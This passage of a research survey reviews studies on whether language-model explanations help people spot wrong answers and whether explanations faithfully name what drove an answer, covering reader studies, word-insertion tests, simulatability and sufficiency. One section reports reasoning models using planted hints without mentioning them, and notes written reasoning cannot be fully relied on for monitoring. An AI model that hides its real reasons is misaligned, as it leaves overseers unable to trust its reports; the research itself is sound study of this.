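| Bentegeac and colleagues | US medical exam, nine models | Token probability; verbalized | AUROC: 0.70–0.87; 0.51–0.70 | Token probability |
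| Bentegeac and colleagues | Same | Same | Brier score: 0.09–0.35; 0.10–0.42 | Token probability |
| Gros and Devanbu | Lines of code, GPT-4o | Token probability; verbalized; agreement; 7B probe | AUROC: 0.61; 0.75; 0.72; 0.78 | Probe |
| Gros and Devanbu | Same | Same | Brier skill: −0.34; −0.18; −0.13; 0.16 | Probe |
| Mallappa | Maths reasoning, 1.5B model | DeepConf score; chain length | AUROC: 0.585; 0.715 (MATH500) and 0.625; 0.636 (GSM8K) | Length on MATH500, tie on GSM8K |
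| Liu and colleagues | TriviaQA, six models | Verbalized; classifiers on internal states | Share of correct predictions | Classifiers for five of six models |

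## Reader studies: whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

People who ask a model a question usually have no source passage or answer key to check its explanation against. To test whether explanations help such readers spot wrong answers, researchers show participants a mixture of right and wrong answers and ask which ones are right.

### What readers conclude from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and each model's confidence was the token probability of its chosen letter, rescaled over the four options. A small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions, and its confidence was P(True). Each model then wrote an explanation for its answer.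 Without seeing the model's confidence, about 40 people per model read the questions and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their calibration was also much worse than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly due to overconfidence. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers who rated their knowledge of a topic highly had almost the same ECE as the others (0.289 versus 0.292).

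The choice of questions probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers picked questions for which the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, which makes it easier to rank the answers by token probability. This selection also kept accuracy between 50% and 63%, leaving more room for overconfidence than an easier set would have.

A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Each response began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the opening phrase. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could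 easily be chance.

### Judgments with and without a justification

Readers can learn something from the question and answer alone, so an explanation is useful only if it improves on that. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure based on this comparison, called error verifiability. It concerns whether readers can judge an answer, not whether they can predict what the model would do on other inputs. This team is different from the Zhu and colleagues who studied calibration and rationales.

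A rater first judges each answer without its justification. The answer then belongs to one of four cells, depending on whether it is right or wrong and whether the rater accepted or rejected it. Next, the rater judges it with the justification, and the researchers calculate v, the share of correct judgments in each cell. The score is the average of the four shares:

v_bal = (v_wrong, accepted + v_wrong, rejected + v_right, rejected + v_right, accepted) / 4

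If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly but has a v_bal of only (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every earlier judgment also scores (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. To score above 0.5, a rater has to correct earlier mistakes at a higher rate than they make new ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested people on 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test each judged whether eight answers were correct without seeing a justification, and did the same for eight others with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgments out of 152 that could easily be chance. The students could evidently check many of the answers themselves, so the justifications could add little.

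Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to avoid this by choosing problems that readers could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

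| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

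In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments both make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, but its figures support this only for the one-sided argument. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, so every kind of explanation seems to have helped a little.

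The help was small, however. No group judged more than 61% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the margin of error for each group is about 7 points. One of the clearer differences was that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided one. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote both kinds of argument, so they aren't strictly self-explanations.

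After judging an answer, participants also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages imply the following counts for the 200 answers shown with full reasoning:

| Participant's report | Answers | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning helped | 113 | 98 (87%) | 51 (45%) |
| Reasoning did not help | 87 | 31 (36%) | 49 (56%) |

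Participants were more likely to accept an answer when they felt they had understood the reasoning, but this feeling was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They reported it after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether the reader can solve the problem without it. Participants who could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 58.9% when they saw the full reasoning. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did better without the reasoning (80.0% against 63.6%). These subgroups are small, but the pattern is consistent with the undergraduates gaining nothing from justifications in maths.

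### Verifiability across training stages and models

For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These raters could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before their verdict when they saw no justification, but had to answer yes or no at once when they saw one. The researchers chose these settings because the models' verdicts came close to the students', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

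This agreement is only moderate, and the two settings differ in more than the justification. A rater might reject a wrong answer after reasoning about it, but accept the same answer when it can't reason first. The score would count that as a failure of the justification.

The researchers followed two models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (their name for instruction tuning) and preference optimization to the final release. In the results for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K below, the last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught with the justification, split by their earlier judgment.

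| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers first accepted | Wrong answers first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Preference optimization | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Final release | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

Accuracy rose by 0.56 in total. Zhu and colleagues describe verifiability as stagnant, which is fair for this model after supervised fine-tuning but not for the whole process. Between the base model and the final release, the verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four tests, and more than half of each rise came from supervised fine-tuning.

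With preference optimization, by contrast, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters caught after seeing a justification fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimization hides signs of error by making all responses more fluent. Across both models and all four tests, of the answers they had first rejected, raters also caught fewer wrong ones and accepted more right ones, which looks like a general shift towards acceptance.

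Another possible explanation is problem difficulty. Accuracy rose from 0.659 to 0.822 at the same stage, so the remaining errors were probably on harder problems, where a faulty step is harder to see. The four cells control for difficulty only roughly, because they depend on a single yes-or-no judgment.

Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better because it keeps the answers fixed. They told a model to rewrite justifications in a more formal style without changing the reasoning. On GSM8K, raters then caught fewer of the wrong answers they had first accepted, by 0.075 to 0.186 across three models. This supports the idea that polished writing hides errors, although the rewriting model may also have smoothed over some faulty steps. The effect was mixed on the harder MATH500 problems.

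Zhu and colleagues also compared finished models. Each cell gives accuracy, then v_bal.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.754, 0.760 | 0.329, 0.765 | 0.563, 0.654 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.779, 0.804 | 0.465, 0.764 | 0.624, 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 0.882, 0.788 | 0.488, 0.782 | 0.628, 0.648 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.978, 0.653 | 0.980, 0.516 | 0.712, 0.639 |
| Grok-4 | 0.927, 0.627 | 0.787, 0.765 | 0.716, 0.539 |
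| Llama4-Maverick | 0.972, 0.640 | 0.903, 0.833 | 0.771, 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959, 0.569 | 0.985, 0.567 | 0.833, 0.563 |

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, though Llama4-Maverick, at 90% accuracy, had the highest score on MATH500. The low scores came from raters missing wrong answers. With DeepSeek-V3's justifications on GSM8K, raters caught only 7% of the wrong answers they had first accepted and 26% of those they had first rejected. With OLMo2-7B's, they caught 47% and 72%.

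Strong models make their few mistakes on the hardest questions, which small raters are likely to get wrong too. Half of Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K depends on the 2% of its answers that were marked wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. The comparison therefore can't establish that strong models write more misleading explanations. Whatever the cause, the errors strong models still make are the ones that explanations least help users spot.

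The same model's scores also vary between experiments. The final Tulu3.1-8B has a v_bal on GSM8K of 0.839 in the comparison of training stages, 0.788 in the comparison of models and 0.757 in the rewriting experiments. A gap of 0.08 between two experiments may therefore mean very little.

### Giving readers more information

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence than when they read the default explanations. The result comes from ratings already collected in the experiment on length and wording. In that experiment, some people read "I am not sure" about an answer with low model confidence, while others read it about an answer with high confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match.

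The improvement came from wording that conveyed the model's internal confidence to readers, not from better reasons. The wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know a better one. Across these experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

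Zhu and colleagues tried a similar approach and found almost no benefit, with v_bal typically rising by less than 0.02. They had a model rewrite the least confident responses to sound uncertain, and varied the share it rewrote. Rewriting all or none of the responses usually worked best, whereas rewriting only some should have worked best if confidence had identified the errors. One of their confidence measures was the average log-probability of every token in the response, a noisier signal than the single-letter probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The raters also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which would not have shown a small drop in their confidence.

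Two other methods did raise the score, and both used information from outside the original justification. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with several others to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to show the doubtful steps. On maths, this raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both tests. The method uses disagreement between samples, which semantic confidence measures.

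Reflect-and-rephrase gave no consistent improvement on factual questions, where comparing responses doesn't reveal which claim is true. Zhu and colleagues therefore used oracle-rephrase. A model splits the justification into claims, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks each one, and the rewritten version has a note beside every claim that is false or that Claude could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. Raters can therefore use reliable warnings about errors, but a user with access to a stronger model could ask it the question directly.

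He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, give a more hopeful result for explanations. They studied people who rely on a vision-language model but cannot see the image, as a blind user might, and showed them scores for the quality of each explanation. One score, visual fidelity, is the share of visual details in the explanation that GPT-4o confirms when it looks at the image. The other, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. After masking any mention of the answers, a separate model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option:

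contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options

In one example, a model was asked what time of day a photo showed and wrongly answered "noon". Its explanation mentioned a clock in the photo but not the time on it. The explanation's support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the other options, so its contrastiveness was about 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. GPT-4o confirmed only half the visual details, so its visual fidelity was 0.50. The product of the two scores, 0.29, would have been a useful warning.

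He and colleagues tested the scores on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. Thirty people per condition judged a balanced set of answers. People who saw the product of the two scores along with the explanation were right 11.1 percentage points more often than people who saw only the explanation, excluding cases where they were unsure. They also accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The scores worked better than random numbers presented in the same way, so the benefit didn't come merely from showing a number.

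Changing the label on a score, such as to a general "AI confidence", made little difference. Readers seem to have used the number as a confidence signal, whatever it was supposed to measure. Scores with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to help them more. The study is therefore good evidence that an automatic check can find information in an explanation that readers miss, but part of that information comes from GPT-4o seeing the image.

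For one model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the researchers also compared token probabilities with the product of the scores. The table gives the difference between the average scores for right and wrong answers, followed by the ECE.

| Test | Token probability | Product of quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.252, 0.046 | 0.320, 0.164 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.055, 0.356 | 0.090, 0.144 |

On A-OKVQA, the token probability was much better calibrated than the quality score. The quality score differed more between right and wrong answers, but perhaps only because its values were more spread out. On MMMU-Pro, the quality score was better on both measures. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, but the model also reasoned before answering, which can by itself make the probability of the final answer less informative. They did not show participants the token probabilities, so we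 don't know from this study whether people would have judged the A-OKVQA answers just as well with those.

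## Intervention tests: whether explanations name what drove the answer

Readers can't tell from an explanation's text alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what drove the answer. To test for this, researchers change part of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation gives that part as a reason.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then insert a random adjective or adverb into the question and run the model again. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. The score is the share of these changed answers whose explanations mention the word.

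*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answering e-SNLI questions, which ask whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one, the text described a teacher warning her students in a museum, and the model answered that this neither implied nor contradicted the statement that she wanted them to enjoy the trip. When "enjoy" became "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction" and mentioned "exultantly" in its explanation.

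The second text described a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model answered that this didn't establish whether he was outdoors, since he could have been sweeping inside. When the text was changed to describe the building as "greyish", the model answered that the text implied he was outdoors. The explanation for this new answer failed the test because it cited only the sweeping, which was already in the original text.

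The counterfactual test has a loophole. A model that repeated the whole question in every explanation would mention every inserted word and get a perfect score. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed it with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The CCT also replaces the yes-or-no change of answer with the shift in the model's answer probabilities:

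shift = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

The sum covers all the possible answers. In the "greyish" example, the probability of "neither" fell from 0.998 to 0.061 and that of "implies" rose from 0.002 to 0.938, so the shift was half of (0.937 + 0.936), or about 0.94. The CCT is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), so it uses the token probabilities to judge the explanations.

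Here is a made-up set of five insertions:

| Inserted word | Shift | Answer changes | Explanation mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | No | No |
| E | 0.0 | No | No |

The explanations mention one of the two answer-changing words, so the original test gives a score of 0.5, while the CCT gives 0.62. If the model had repeated the whole question each time, the original score would rise to 1, but there would be no correlation because every word would count as mentioned.

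The CCT requires the probability of every answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues therefore propose the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word and whether the answer changes. In the example, it is only 0.17, because word C moved the probabilities by 0.4 without changing the answer, and the phi-CCT counts that as no effect. Over many insertions, such differences mostly average out. Across the models, datasets and prompts in their study, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%. Correcting for indiscriminate mentions evidently matters much more than measuring the shift more finely.

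Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use token probabilities differently, to test whether an explanation favours the model's answer over the opposite one. They add the explanation to the question and compare the odds of the two answers with and without it:

score = ln(odds with explanation) − ln(odds without explanation)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, to a hotel review being genuine. If adding the model's own explanation to the prompt lowers the probability to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the score is ln 3 − ln 4 = −0.29. The score is negative because the explanation lowered the probability of the answer it was supposed to justify.

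Zhao and Daumé tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on genuine and fake reviews, and 62% to 86% of the explanations failed. In one example, GPT-4 gave very positive language as a reason for calling a review genuine and also for calling it fake. The failure rate may reflect the task as much as the models. The models needed training on labelled reviews to do better than chance, and a model can learn to recognize fake reviews from patterns it can't describe. Training the models to write higher-scoring explanations raised the scores by 43% to 292%, but raised a separate measure of faithfulness by only 1.5% to 9.7%.

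### How the length of an explanation distorts the score

Inserting random words rarely changes a model's answer. On a test where models find the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. Because changes are so rare, the correlation depends heavily on how long the explanations are.

Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, of which 20 change the answer. When told to be concise, the model mentions 10 of these 20 words and 49 of the other 980. When told to be comprehensive, it mentions 18 and 294. Let TPR be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, FPR the share of other words they mention, and k the ratio of answer-changing words to other words. Then

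phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

| Instruction | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT, 20 of 1,000 words change the answer | phi-CCT, 500 of 1,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

With 20 answer-changing words, the concise explanations seem more faithful, because the 294 unnecessary mentions outweigh the 8 extra useful ones. If half the words changed the answer, the comprehensive explanations would score higher, even though the model's behavior would be the same. The ranking therefore depends partly on which words the researchers happened to insert.

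F-AUROC, the other new measure from Siegel, Heess and colleagues, avoids this problem. It treats an explanation as a classifier that marks the words it mentions as important and the rest as unimportant. The researchers ask for explanations at five levels of detail, plot TPR against FPR for each, and compute the area under the outer boundary of the points. The two points in the table would give an area of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance. The number of answer-changing words does not affect the area, because TPR is calculated only over those words and FPR only over the others.

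A model that doesn't follow length instructions produces only one distinct point, which tends to reduce its area. F-AUROC therefore also depends on how well a model can vary its level of detail on request.

### Results from 75 models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues applied these measures to 41 instruction-tuned models and 34 base models from 13 families. The models with published parameters had between 500 million and 72 billion. The questions came from e-SNLI, the common-sense violation test and a set of five-option common-sense questions, with 20,000 insertions for each.

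Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC. Every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most closely related to it. This extends an earlier result in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, where CCT scores rose with model size in the Llama-2 family but varied a lot between tasks. Instruction tuning made it possible to control how much the models mentioned, but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning important words and leaving out unimportant ones.

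This is some of the best evidence that explanations improve as models do, but it compares different models, not one model's right and wrong answers. The tests also count a word as mentioned if it appears anywhere in the explanation, even if it isn't presented as a reason. The researchers acknowledge that a model could do well just by favouring adjectives and adverbs in its explanations.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that language models can react to tiny changes in form, such as a missing comma. An inserted word may therefore change an answer regardless of what the word means. If almost any edit would have changed the answer, an inserted word such as "greyish" was not much of a reason for the change, and an explanation could not sensibly have cited it. Few faithfulness tests measure this sensitivity separately.

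### Hints that the model uses but does not mention

On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reason for its answer is usually also an acceptable one, so it need not be left out of the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to cases where the real reason and the acceptable one differ. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, created such cases in a test.

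In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. For instance, a prompt asking who the first US president was might add that a professor thinks the answer is Obama. If the model answers "Washington" without the hint and "Obama" with it, the hint almost certainly changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

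A chain of thought can fail this test even if it affects the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the reasoning describes what led to the answer. For example, a model could use a hint to choose a conclusion, write an argument for it that doesn't mention the hint, and then take its answer from that argument. The reasoning would then be causally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

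Both models are now old, and the test is harder to repeat on newer ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In 2026, developers generally reported that written reasoning helped them monitor their models, but that they could not rely on it to fully explain why a model acted.

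### Predicting what the model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions, without using random words or hints. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered binary questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five models then acted as predictors. Each predictor saw the original case, the first model's answer and a second case that usually differed in at most two features. It predicted how the first model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

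The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Their main measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

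Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

In one such dilemma, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to continue again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved. All five predictors were wrong for about 6% to 9% of the frontier models' explanations, compared with 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

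Some models can't be predicted perfectly because they answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score.

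NSG rose steadily with model size in Qwen 3 and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend in the commercial models. The researchers suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested whether three models' explanations mentioned the concepts that most affected their answers. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it found that faithfulness tended to fall as size increased.

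The study also followed the Olmo 3 models through training. NSG was flat or fell between the first pretraining checkpoint and the final base model, then generally rose during post-training, reaching 34.3% in the final version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Post-training usually damages the calibration of token probabilities, so this result fits the view that explanations improve while probabilities deteriorate. However, it comes from a single model family, and it shows that the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behavior, not that they became better signs of a correct answer.

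### Whether a model knows more about itself than other models do

An explanation can be helpful without drawing on self-knowledge. If a model diagnoses heart disease in a patient with chest pain, another model can guess that the chest pain mattered. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table covers the three best models in each family.

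| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped the predictors more than other models' explanations did in every family, and the uncertainty ranges for all five differences exclude zero. The researchers interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore the kind of reason any capable model would give for that answer, rather than something specific to the model that gave it.

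People may gain much less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. Participants saw 50 questions, each with seven variations. They predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them.

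Language models gained much more from explanations on the same task. A weaker model improved by about 0.31 on average, and a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations, improved by about 0.15. Some of this improvement may come from the models guessing more often when they had explanations. Without them, the weaker model's accuracy on one type of question was 0.405, worse than a coin flip, probably because the models could decline to guess. Chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations helped almost equally.

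### Explanations that help but leave too much out

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, apply a stricter standard. They call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 62-year-old with high blood pressure, and its explanation cites only blood pressure. If the model predicts no heart disease for a 30-year-old with the same blood pressure, the explanation is insufficient because it omits age, which also affected the prediction, though blood pressure may have mattered too.

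Nguyen and colleagues run this test on free text by having the model itself write alternative inputs that would fit its explanation. The model then answers these inputs, and the researchers compare its distribution of answers with the original one. This should favour the model, because the alternatives are based on its own interpretation of the explanation.

The explanations were still generally insufficient, and sufficiency was only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy or output uncertainty. An earlier version of the abstract, under the title *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. Both results conflict with the clear improvement with model size that Siegel, Heess and colleagues found.

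The conflict is mostly about what counts as faithful. An explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79% is useful but probably far from sufficient, since 21% of the predictions are still wrong. A larger model could also get better at mentioning an inserted word while still leaving out other things that affected its answer, which would improve its results on word-insertion tests but not the sufficiency of its explanations.

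The result of a test also depends on which alternative inputs are used. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if a model's output can vary given the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one set of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, blood pressure alone might be enough to predict a model's diagnosis in a clinic where every patient is over 60, but not in one that also treats younger patients. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used cases that differed only slightly from the original. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the cases became less similar to the original.

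A factor can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Suppose a model rejects any loan applicant who has no income or a recent bankruptcy, and one applicant has both. Either fact is sufficient for rejection, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. An explanation that cites only the bankruptcy would pass a sufficiency test and fail a necessity test. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) had models name their top three factors and checked them against both criteria. The models' rankings partly agreed with the measured effects, though how closely varied by model and use. The three factors they named were not reliably the strongest by either criterion.

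### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can ask a model to edit the input so that its answer changes, instead of asking why it chose that answer. The edited input is called a counterfactual self-explanation. For example, if a model classifies a film review as positive, it might replace "a wonderful film" with "a dreadful film". The researchers then give the edited review back to the model and check whether its answer changes.

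Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, using film reviews and e-SNLI. The share of edits that changed the answer rose with model size (correlation 0.87), by 12 percentage points for each doubling. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as relevant (correlation 0.78).

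With one prompt, the model had to identify its main reasons before editing. The edits were smaller and matched the human annotations better, but they changed the answer less often. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people while being less accurate about what drove the model's answer.

Editing an input to change the answer is also fairly easy for a capable model. Almost any competent classifier would label a review negative if it called the film dreadful, so a model can succeed with general knowledge of reviews and no knowledge of itself. Finding the smallest change that works is harder. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants who earn less than $40,000, and an applicant earns $30,000. Raising the income to $90,000 changes the decision but reveals little about where the threshold is, while raising it to $31,000 doesn't change the decision.

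*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that models asked for a change that would alter the answer usually succeeded, but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they typically changed too little to alter the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues report that most edits stayed close to the original text, but they do not claim that the edits were the smallest possible, and even a one-word edit can go far beyond what was needed.

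### Faithfulness on right and wrong answers

The intervention tests so far don't support treating a faithful explanation as a sign that an answer is right, because they rarely compare right answers with wrong ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers some indirect evidence from 18 models, which also rated their confidence as high, medium or low.

| Stated confidence | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | Predictors' accuracy with explanation | Model's answers that were right |
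|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped the predictors more when the model was more confident, but the more confident answers were no more likely to be right. Low-confidence answers were right most often, but made up only about 2% of the data. The link between confidence and faithfulness was consistent in the commercial models and mixed in the open ones.

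One possible reason is that a model with a clear rule for a case can be confident and describe the rule, whether or not the rule is good. The questions may also have made it hard to predict correctness from confidence. A short list of facts about a patient often isn't enough to tell whether that person has heart disease, and the models got only a little over half the answers right.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. Three language models judged pairs of records from ten datasets and scored the importance of each part of the records. If the scores are faithful, hiding the highest-scoring parts should reduce the model's performance the most.

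For one of the three models, the explanations were much more faithful when the answer was right. For the other two, faithfulness was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Faithfulness may help to identify right answers in some models, but a user can't assume it will in a new one.

The model's own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that repeatedly change the records and observe the model's answers identified the important parts more reliably, but each explanation requires many model runs. Teofili and colleagues cut the number of runs by up to a factor of ten by using the model's own explanations to decide which changes to try first.

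They also point out that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can be useful. Suppose a model labels a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 as the same camera, and its explanation correctly gives the brand name as the reason. Someone who knows that the model numbers matter can then see the mistake. If the explanation had falsely cited a comparison of the model numbers, that person would have had to check the records to find the mistake.

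## What token probabilities reveal about how an answer was reached

Suppose a model labels the two Nikon cameras as the same product with a probability of 0.95. To find out why, a researcher can hide part of the records and measure the probability again. If it falls to 0.40 without the brand name but only to 0.94 without the colour, the brand name had a large effect on the answer and the colour had almost none. The CCT uses such shifts to test explanations.

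Such a comparison measures the effect of one change to one input. It doesn't show the steps that led from the brand name to the answer, and it can miss a cause if another fact, such as the shared lens mount, was enough for a match on its own. Hiding words can also make a record so unusual that the gap itself affects the model's output.

### Measuring a preference and asking about it

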